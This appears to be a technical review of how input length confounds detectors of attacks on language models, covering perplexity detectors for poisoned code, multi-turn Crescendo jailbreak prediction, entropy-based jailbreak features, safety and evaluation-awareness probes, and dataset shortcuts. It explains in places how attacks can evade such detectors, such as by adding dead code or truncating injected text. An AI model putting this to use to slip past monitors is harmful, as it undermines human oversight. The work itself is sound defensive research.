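DePA removes one effect of length that remains in KillBadCode. A little algebra turns its line score into

standardised score = (average perplexity after deleting a line − perplexity after deleting this line) / standard deviation

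where the average and standard deviation cover all the one-line deletions from the same program. Every deletion from a long program has a small effect, but the standard deviation is small too, so the scale cancels out. (The published pseudocode also squares the line scores first, which makes little difference when they are close together.)

The number of lines still affects whether DePA can flag a program. In any set of *N* values, the highest is at most √(*N* − 1) standard deviations above the average. For three lines the limit is 1.41, so DePA cannot flag a program of three lines or fewer. If an attacker adds two lines of dead code to a three-line program, the limit rises to 2 and an alarm becomes possible. Among very short programs, DePA would therefore do better than guessing even if it flagged lines at random.

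Longer programs have the opposite problem. If line scores followed a normal distribution, a little over half of clean eight-line programs would contain a line above the threshold, and more than 85% of clean 27-line programs would. But the published F1 scores imply that DePA flagged at most about 15% of the clean programs in MBPP, a set of beginners' Python exercises that average eight lines. One plausible reason is that deleting a function's first line makes the rest much harder to predict. That line's outlying score would increase the standard deviation and keep the other lines below the threshold.

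Length also complicates a test in which Tsai and colleagues inserted increasing amounts of dead code. DePA's F1 on MBPP rose from 0.28 with one insertion to 0.41 with 20, which they attribute to DePA's line-by-line method. But after 20 insertions, dead code made up 86% of each poisoned program, so an eight-line exercise would have grown to about 60 lines. Counting lines alone would probably have separated these programs from the clean exercises almost perfectly. A fairer test would add the same number of ordinary lines to the clean programs.

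The length of each line affects its score as well. If a line has *k* tokens with an average surprisal of *a*, deleting it lowers the program's average cross-entropy by

drop = k × (a − m) / (n − k)

again ignoring effects on later tokens. In a 100-token program that averages 3 nats, deleting a 20-token line that averages 4 lowers the average by 0.25. Deleting a three-token line that averages 8 lowers it by only 0.15, although its tokens are much more surprising. DePA thus favours long lines that are slightly unusual over short ones that are very unusual. Multiplying the drop by (*n* − *k*) / *k* would give the line's excess surprisal per token, but this would be noisy for short lines.

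Tsai and colleagues warn that DePA may work less well when one statement covers several lines or one line contains several statements. Reformatting a program could therefore change DePA's result without changing what the program does.

DePA also identified which lines were dead code with an average accuracy of 0.85, compared with 0.20 to 0.41 for the versions of ONION. With a single insertion per program, it averaged 0.94 on MBPP and between 0.75 and 0.98 on the other three datasets. The lowest figure is apparently for APPS, a collection of competition problems whose programs average 27 lines. These programs are harder as well as longer, so the result does not isolate the effect of length.

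### Results at different lengths

Li and colleagues report results by length band for CodeSnitch, their benchmark for testing whether a detector can tell if a function was in a model's training data. This task differs from detecting malicious code. Low perplexity suggests that a function was in the training data, because models tend to predict code they have seen before more easily. But the results show how well perplexity separates two groups of functions of similar length.

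The bands covered functions of 100 to 600 tokens, in steps of 100. With the 7-billion-parameter model StarCoder2, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.536 for functions of 100 to 200 tokens and 0.615 for those of 200 to 300. Most of the other methods also improved between these two bands, but they did not improve consistently at greater lengths. Min-K%++, which uses only the least probable tokens after adjusting for the model's uncertainty, fell from 0.635 in the second band to 0.588 in the third. A method that trains a classifier on the model's code completions scored 0.833 in the first band but only 0.559 in the second.

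Less noise in the average does not explain the improvement in perplexity's AUROC. If the signal stayed the same and the noise shrank as 1/√n, the AUROC would rise only from 0.536 to about 0.546. The longer functions may contain more distinctive code, or the training examples in that band may differ from the other functions in another way. Chance could also account for part of the change, since the standard error of an AUROC near 0.5 would be about 0.024 with 300 functions of each kind in a band. The bands leave out functions of fewer than 100 tokens, where the effects of length should be strongest.

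CodeSnitch also includes a correction, called zlib, that can make the dependence on length worse. It divides a function's average log probability by its compressed size. The average already accounts for the number of tokens, so the division introduces length again. If two functions both have an average log probability of −1 nat per token, one that compresses to 100 bytes scores −0.01 and one that compresses to 400 bytes scores −0.0025. Higher scores count as evidence of training data, so the method is biased towards longer functions. Over eight models, its AUROC on Python averaged 0.589, compared with 0.612 for perplexity alone. Li and colleagues suggest that compression is a poor measure of the complexity of code, but the extra adjustment for length may also have contributed.

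Even within a length band, perplexity can reflect the age of the code. Li and colleagues kept the same training examples and replaced the other functions with newer ones. Perplexity's average AUROC rose from 0.578 with the original functions to 0.629 with functions from late 2025 and 0.738 with those from 2026. They suggest that newer code uses names and libraries that were not in the models' training data. A security test that compared old clean programs with recent malicious ones could therefore give a misleadingly good result, even if all the programs had the same length.

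## What have studies found after removing length from a detector?

No published study appears to report how well a perplexity detector separates attacks from benign inputs of the same length. The closest evidence comes from studies that use likelihood scores to detect things other than attacks, and from studies of attack detectors that use other measures. Removing the effect of length left some of their results almost unchanged, but weakened, erased or reversed others.

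### The closest tests

Janga and Zhan's study of machine-written text is the closest in method, because it scores text with GPT-2 and holds length fixed. They set a separate threshold for each length, which kept the false positive rate at 5% on average. None of the three detectors caught at least 80% of machine-written passages at any length from 10 to 200 tokens. Janga and Zhan estimate that the GPT-2 score would need about 1,100 tokens to reach 80%.

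That estimate doesn't carry over to attacks, because extra ordinary text dilutes an adversarial suffix, while each extra token of machine-written text adds evidence. Li and colleagues also tested perplexity on code within length bands, but they were separating a model's training data from other code, not attacks from benign programs.

*Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) uses regression to adjust a likelihood score for length. The score is used to detect from a model's answers whether the model has a hidden leaning, such as a love of owls. It is a log-likelihood ratio summed over the answer's tokens, so it grows with length, and some of the models write longer answers than others. Regressing out length changed the AUROC for a single answer by at most 0.01 in every comparison except the owl-loving model against a model with no prompt, where the AUROC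 fell from 0.88 to 0.81. The AUROCs in the other comparisons had little room to fall, since they were only 0.54 to 0.62 after adjustment. Unlike perplexity, a likelihood ratio compares two probabilities for the same tokens, which probably cancels much of the difficulty of predicting an opening.

*SCI-Defense* (2026) comes closer to a length-matched test of attacks. The attacker adds persuasive text to a product description so that a language model ranks the product higher. When the detector used only length, 5.4% of the original attacks succeeded. The researchers then shortened the description and the added text so that length no longer revealed the attack. They tested several versions, two of which appear below.

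| Detector | Half description, half attack | Mostly attack text |
|---|---|---|
| Length only (AUROC) | 0.468 | 0.509 |
| Content detector (AUROC) | 0.821 | 0.956 |
| Successful attacks the content detector blocked | 17 of 69 | 7 of 59 |

The content detector still ranked attacks above ordinary descriptions, but at its preset threshold it missed most of the successful ones. Shortening the attacks had also removed much of the content it was meant to detect. Across all length-controlled versions, the attacks that went undetected kept only 34% of the added text on average. Truncating attacks to match lengths can therefore make them less anomalous as well as shorter.

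AUROC can also hide a loss in performance at fixed length. The email classifier that Szczepaniak and colleagues tested ranked attacks almost perfectly at every length, but the false positive rate needed to catch every attack rose from 0.2% at 20 words to 29.6% at 2,000, with a dip to 5.6% at 500.

### Attacks spread over a conversation

Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PsychoPass*, tried to predict whether an attack made over several messages would succeed. They generated 7,525 conversations in which Llama 3.1 8B attacked three other models and a copy of itself using Crescendo, a strategy that begins with harmless questions and moves towards a forbidden request in small steps. They converted each message to a vector, treated the conversation as a path through those vectors, and trained classifiers on features such as the path's total length and how often it turned back.

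The classifiers had an AUROC of 0.991, but this came almost entirely from the number of turns (one user message and one reply each). Conversations stopped as soon as the attack succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average, while every failed attack ran to the limit of eight. Removing the turn count from the features changed nothing, because the classifiers could use the total length of the path instead.

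In this experiment, conversation length was a consequence of the label because the stopping rule tied success to short conversations. An attacker, by contrast, can choose how long to make a prompt. A monitor on a live conversation would not have the total number of turns in advance.

Ozmen and Majumdar then kept only conversations with at least six turns and used the first six of each. The AUROC fell to between 0.653 and 0.700, depending on the classifier and how the vectors were made. With only the first two turns, one classifier still reached 0.61. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier that uses message content, scored 0.57 on six turns and 0.49 on four.

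Equalising the lengths also changed which attacks were in the test. The published percentages imply that the test kept nearly all of the roughly 2,290 failed attacks but only about 640 of the 5,240 successful ones. The successful attacks that remained were slow, and slow successes may resemble failures more than quick successes do. The fall in AUROC therefore reflects both the removal of length and the change in the sample.

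The study also estimates how much of the original signal came from length. It converts each AUROC into a distance between the two groups, in standard deviations:

distance = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. An AUROC of 0.991 gives 3.35 and one of 0.700 gives 0.74. Since (0.74 / 3.35)² is about 5%, the study attributes 95% of the squared distance to length. The calculation assumes that length features are normally distributed and independent of the others within each group. The first assumption fits poorly when every failure has exactly eight turns, so the 95% is only a rough guide.

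All 7,525 conversations were attacks, so the remaining AUROC of up to 0.70 measures how well the method separates successful attacks from failed ones. It does not measure how often the method raises false alarms on ordinary conversations.

### A reversal that length could explain

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, looked for signs of jailbreaks in how predictive entropy changes from the start of a prompt to its end. At each position, they converted the model's state at an intermediate layer directly into next-token probabilities and computed the entropy. On two of the three models, the highest-scoring feature was monotonicity, which measures how consistently the entropy moves in one direction.

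Monotonicity had an average AUROC of 0.941 on Llama 3.1 8B, 0.941 on Qwen3 8B and 0.759 on Gemma 7B when the benign prompts came from UltraChat and WildJailbreak. When the researchers replaced these with harmless requests on sensitive subjects from JailbreakBench, the averages fell to 0.348, 0.347 and 0.436. The table gives the Llama results for each collection of harmful prompts. The 0.53 is calculated from the published average.

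| Harmful prompts | Against UltraChat | Against WildJailbreak | Against JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.971 | 0.999 | 0.53 |
| HarmBench | 0.956 | 0.996 | 0.420 |
| StrongREJECT | 0.790 | 0.936 | 0.090 |

Nikolenko and colleagues attribute the collapse to overlap, because the new benign prompts resemble harmful ones in subject and wording. But complete overlap would lower the AUROC only to 0.5, so overlap can't explain an AUROC of 0.09, at which the benign prompt scored as more harmful than the harmful one in 91% of pairs.

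Length could account for the reversal. Nikolenko and colleagues did not control for it, and they list a comparison with a length baseline as future work. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that HarmBench requests average 18 tokens and none exceeds 39, while WildJailbreak's benign prompts that imitate jailbreaks average 191. If Nikolenko and colleagues used similar samples, a rule that flagged short prompts would have separated the two collections almost perfectly. The four JailbreakBench prompts quoted in their appendix are also short, at 8 to 11 words.

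The paper defines monotonicity in two ways. The main text gives the share of steps between neighbouring tokens that go in the harmful direction. The appendix describes upward changes relative to all changes in entropy. One 11-word example has a score of 0.297, which is not a possible share of about ten steps, so the results probably use the appendix version. A little algebra turns that version into

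score = 1/2 + (last entropy − first entropy) / (2 × total movement)

Total movement adds up the size of every step, up or down, so it grows with the number of tokens. The difference between the last and first entropies does not keep growing, so the score approaches 0.5 as prompts get longer.

| Tokens in prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| 12 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 0.38 |
| 40 | 0.45 |
| 191 | 0.49 |

On Llama and Qwen, a lower score counts as more harmful. If the score rose with length, an 18-token request would look harmful beside a 191-token benign prompt and harmless beside a 12-token one. On Gemma, a higher score counts as more harmful, so the same formula works with the signs reversed.

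The differences between the harmful collections also fit the formula. StrongREJECT's requests tend to be more detailed than AdvBench's, so they are probably longer. If so, the formula predicts that StrongREJECT will show the weakest separation from long benign prompts and the strongest reversal against short ones. Both occurred on Llama and Qwen.

In another result from the appendix, the plain average of predictive entropy at the last layer had a mean AUROC of 0.912 on Llama and 0.919 on Qwen over the original benign collections. Short prompts tend to have a higher average, so a difference in length alone could also produce this result.

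These results don't prove that length caused the reversal, since the subjects and phrasing of the benign prompts also changed. Recomputing the scores on harmful and benign prompts with equal token counts would test whether it did. If length is the cause, the values near 1 and the value of 0.09 should both move towards 0.5.

### Similarity between programs

Two studies of code models found length effects in a different measurement. A model represents each token of a program as a vector. To compare two programs, researchers often average each program's vectors and calculate the cosine of the angle between the two averages. A value of 1 means the averages point in the same direction. Some researchers have used this method to argue that code models represent Python as a hub, with other languages close to it.

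Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, show why the measure depends on length. The vectors all share a common direction, plus variation that acts like noise. Averaging over more tokens reduces the noise and leaves the common direction. For programs of *m* and *n* tokens with unrelated content, the expected similarity is about

1 / √((1 + ρ/m) × (1 + ρ/n))

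where ρ is the strength of the noise relative to the common direction. If ρ is 10, two 20-token programs have a similarity of 0.67 and two 200-token programs have 0.95.

Mitra and Kumar tested four code models on 164 problems with solutions in Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. The ratio of the shortest solution's length to the longest's explained 52–75% of the variation in how close other languages were to Python. They then used centred kernel alignment, which compares matched tokens without averaging them first. In CodeLlama 7B, the share of variation explained by length and two other code features fell from 72% to 13%. The standardised effect of length went from +0.86 to −0.37.

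Languages still looked similar to one another under the new measure, with values from 0.52 to 0.997 depending on the model, but Python no longer stood out. The formula only partly explains why Python had stood out before. It makes Python look closer to the other languages when its solution is nearly as long as theirs, which matches the positive effect. But Python's solutions were usually the shortest, which should have made Python look less similar on average rather than more.

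Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, controlled for length by selecting programs. They used 7,735 competition solutions in 11 languages, with average lengths ranging from about 280 characters in Python to 1,700 in Rust. Before any control, the similarity between a language's code and English problem descriptions correlated strongly with code length in two of the three models, with rank correlations of up to 0.88 and 0.96. For similarity between programming languages, the correlations with length were at most 0.49.

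Diera and colleagues then kept only solutions of 200 to 800 characters and subtracted the average vector to remove the common direction. Similar languages still grouped together, but no language was at the centre of all the groups. High-level scripting languages were still the closest to English. The result supports a special link between Python and English, but not the idea that Python is central among programming languages.

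This selection reduced the gap in average length from sixfold to 1.6-fold, so some of the length effect may remain. It may also have changed the mix of problems. Keeping only solutions of 200 to 800 characters removes Python's shortest solutions and leaves Rust's shorter ones, which are probably to easier problems. The study also removed the common direction at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from length.

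### Why the outcomes differ

The effect of removing length varies between studies. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) compares how models respond to harmful and benign prompts in encoded form. The harmful prompts were longer (86 characters against 74), and length alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.654. Shuffling the labels only among prompts of similar length showed that the length difference did not account for the gap in the models' responses. Measuring length in tokens instead of characters changed the gap between harmful and benign prompts of similar length by at most 0.02.

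*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tests whether a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activations, can recognise specious research methods. Removing the direction in the activations that best predicted prompt length lowered the probe's AUROC on new subject areas from 0.92 to 0.79. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.49, about chance, in one subject area, but 0.94 in another because the templates for sound and specious methods had different lengths. An average over subjects would not show where the confounding came from.

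Controlling for length can also remove a signal nearly completely. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) found that prompts with a higher type–token ratio (the number of different words divided by the total) tended to get better-rated answers. The correlation was 0.257 but fell close to zero after controlling for word count. Long texts repeat more words, so the ratio mostly reflected length.

| Result | Before removing length | After |
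|---|---|---|
| Hidden intentions, most comparisons (AUROC) | 0.54–0.62 | Within 0.01 |
| Specious methods (AUROC) | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Success of multi-turn attacks (AUROC) | 0.991 | 0.653–0.700 |
| Type–token ratio and answer ratings (correlation) | 0.257 | About 0 |
| Length's effect on closeness to Python | +0.86 | −0.37 |

The last row reports how an effect of length changed with the measure of similarity, not a detector's accuracy. In the other rows, how much accuracy a detector loses depends on how closely its score follows length and how much the groups differ in length. In one scenario of *Latent Safety Probes* (2026), a probe on a Mistral model beat the length baseline by only 2.5 percentage points, though a probe can detect something other than length even when the length baseline is strong.

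Software researchers had a similar dispute two decades ago over whether a signal that disappears after controlling for size was spurious. In object-oriented programming, a class is a unit of code that groups data with the functions that use it. Khaled El Emam and colleagues (2001) studied a large C++ telecommunications system in *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-Oriented Metrics*. Several measures of a class's design, such as how many other classes it depends on, were associated with faults, but none of these associations remained after the researchers controlled for class size.

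William Evanco objected in a 2003 comment that size does not meet the definition of a confounder. Developers can measure many design features before the code exists, so those features come before size. A class with many connections may be long because of them, and controlling for size would then be over-adjustment. Controlling for length can be over-adjustment in the same way when a suffix lengthens a prompt.

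Later evidence gave some support to adjusting for size when the goal is prediction. *An In-Depth Study of the Potentially Confounding Effect of Class Size in Fault Prediction* (Yuming Zhou and colleagues, 2014) found that removing size from the measures by linear regression generally improved fault prediction. This does not answer Evanco's causal objection, because a measure can predict better after adjustment even if some of the removed effect was real.

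### Shortcuts that survive

A detector can also learn to recognise where its test data came from. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained a classifier on Llama 3.1 8B's activations for 105,000 prompts from 18 collections. Its AUROC was 0.996 on new prompts from the same collections. When Fomin held out each collection in turn for testing, the pooled AUROC was 0.912. Another classifier identified a prompt's collection 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

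The collection a prompt came from often revealed whether it was an attack, because several collections contained only attacks or only benign prompts. Every prompt in Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password, follows the same system message about keeping that password secret. The classifier was right on 99.5% of new Mosscap prompts when it had trained on other Mosscap prompts, but on only 79.4% when it had not.

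Fomin did not control for length, so length may have contributed to these gaps. But choosing benign prompts as long as the Mosscap prompts would leave the telltale system message in place. This shortcut would therefore probably still work, although the study did not test that.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) studies probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and casual user messages only 113, so the researchers sorted both into 30 length bands and drew equal numbers of each kind from every band. This gave them 1,076 of each kind, with closely matched lengths. The probe still responded to format, and tended to classify casual messages as tests after a language model had rewritten them in a different format.

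Removing source information can damage a detector, much as over-adjusting for length can. Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the collections. Accuracy on unseen collections fell by 1.75 percentage points overall. However, it rose by 21.4 points on one set of email attacks and fell by 34.4 points on a set of attacks hidden in tool results. Switching off 14 features that depended on particular collections barely changed the AUROC, because other features carried the same information. In the conversation study, path length similarly replaced the turn count.

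Testing a detector on two harmless collections can reveal whether it responds to the source of a prompt. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe on an early layer separated two such collections with an AUROC of 0.866, but harmful from benign prompts with only 0.643. A probe on a middle layer reached 0.933 on harmful versus benign prompts, but it also separated the harmless collections at 0.792. With its threshold set to block about 1% of general instructions, the middle-layer probe blocked 26% of the benign prompts in the paper's benchmark.
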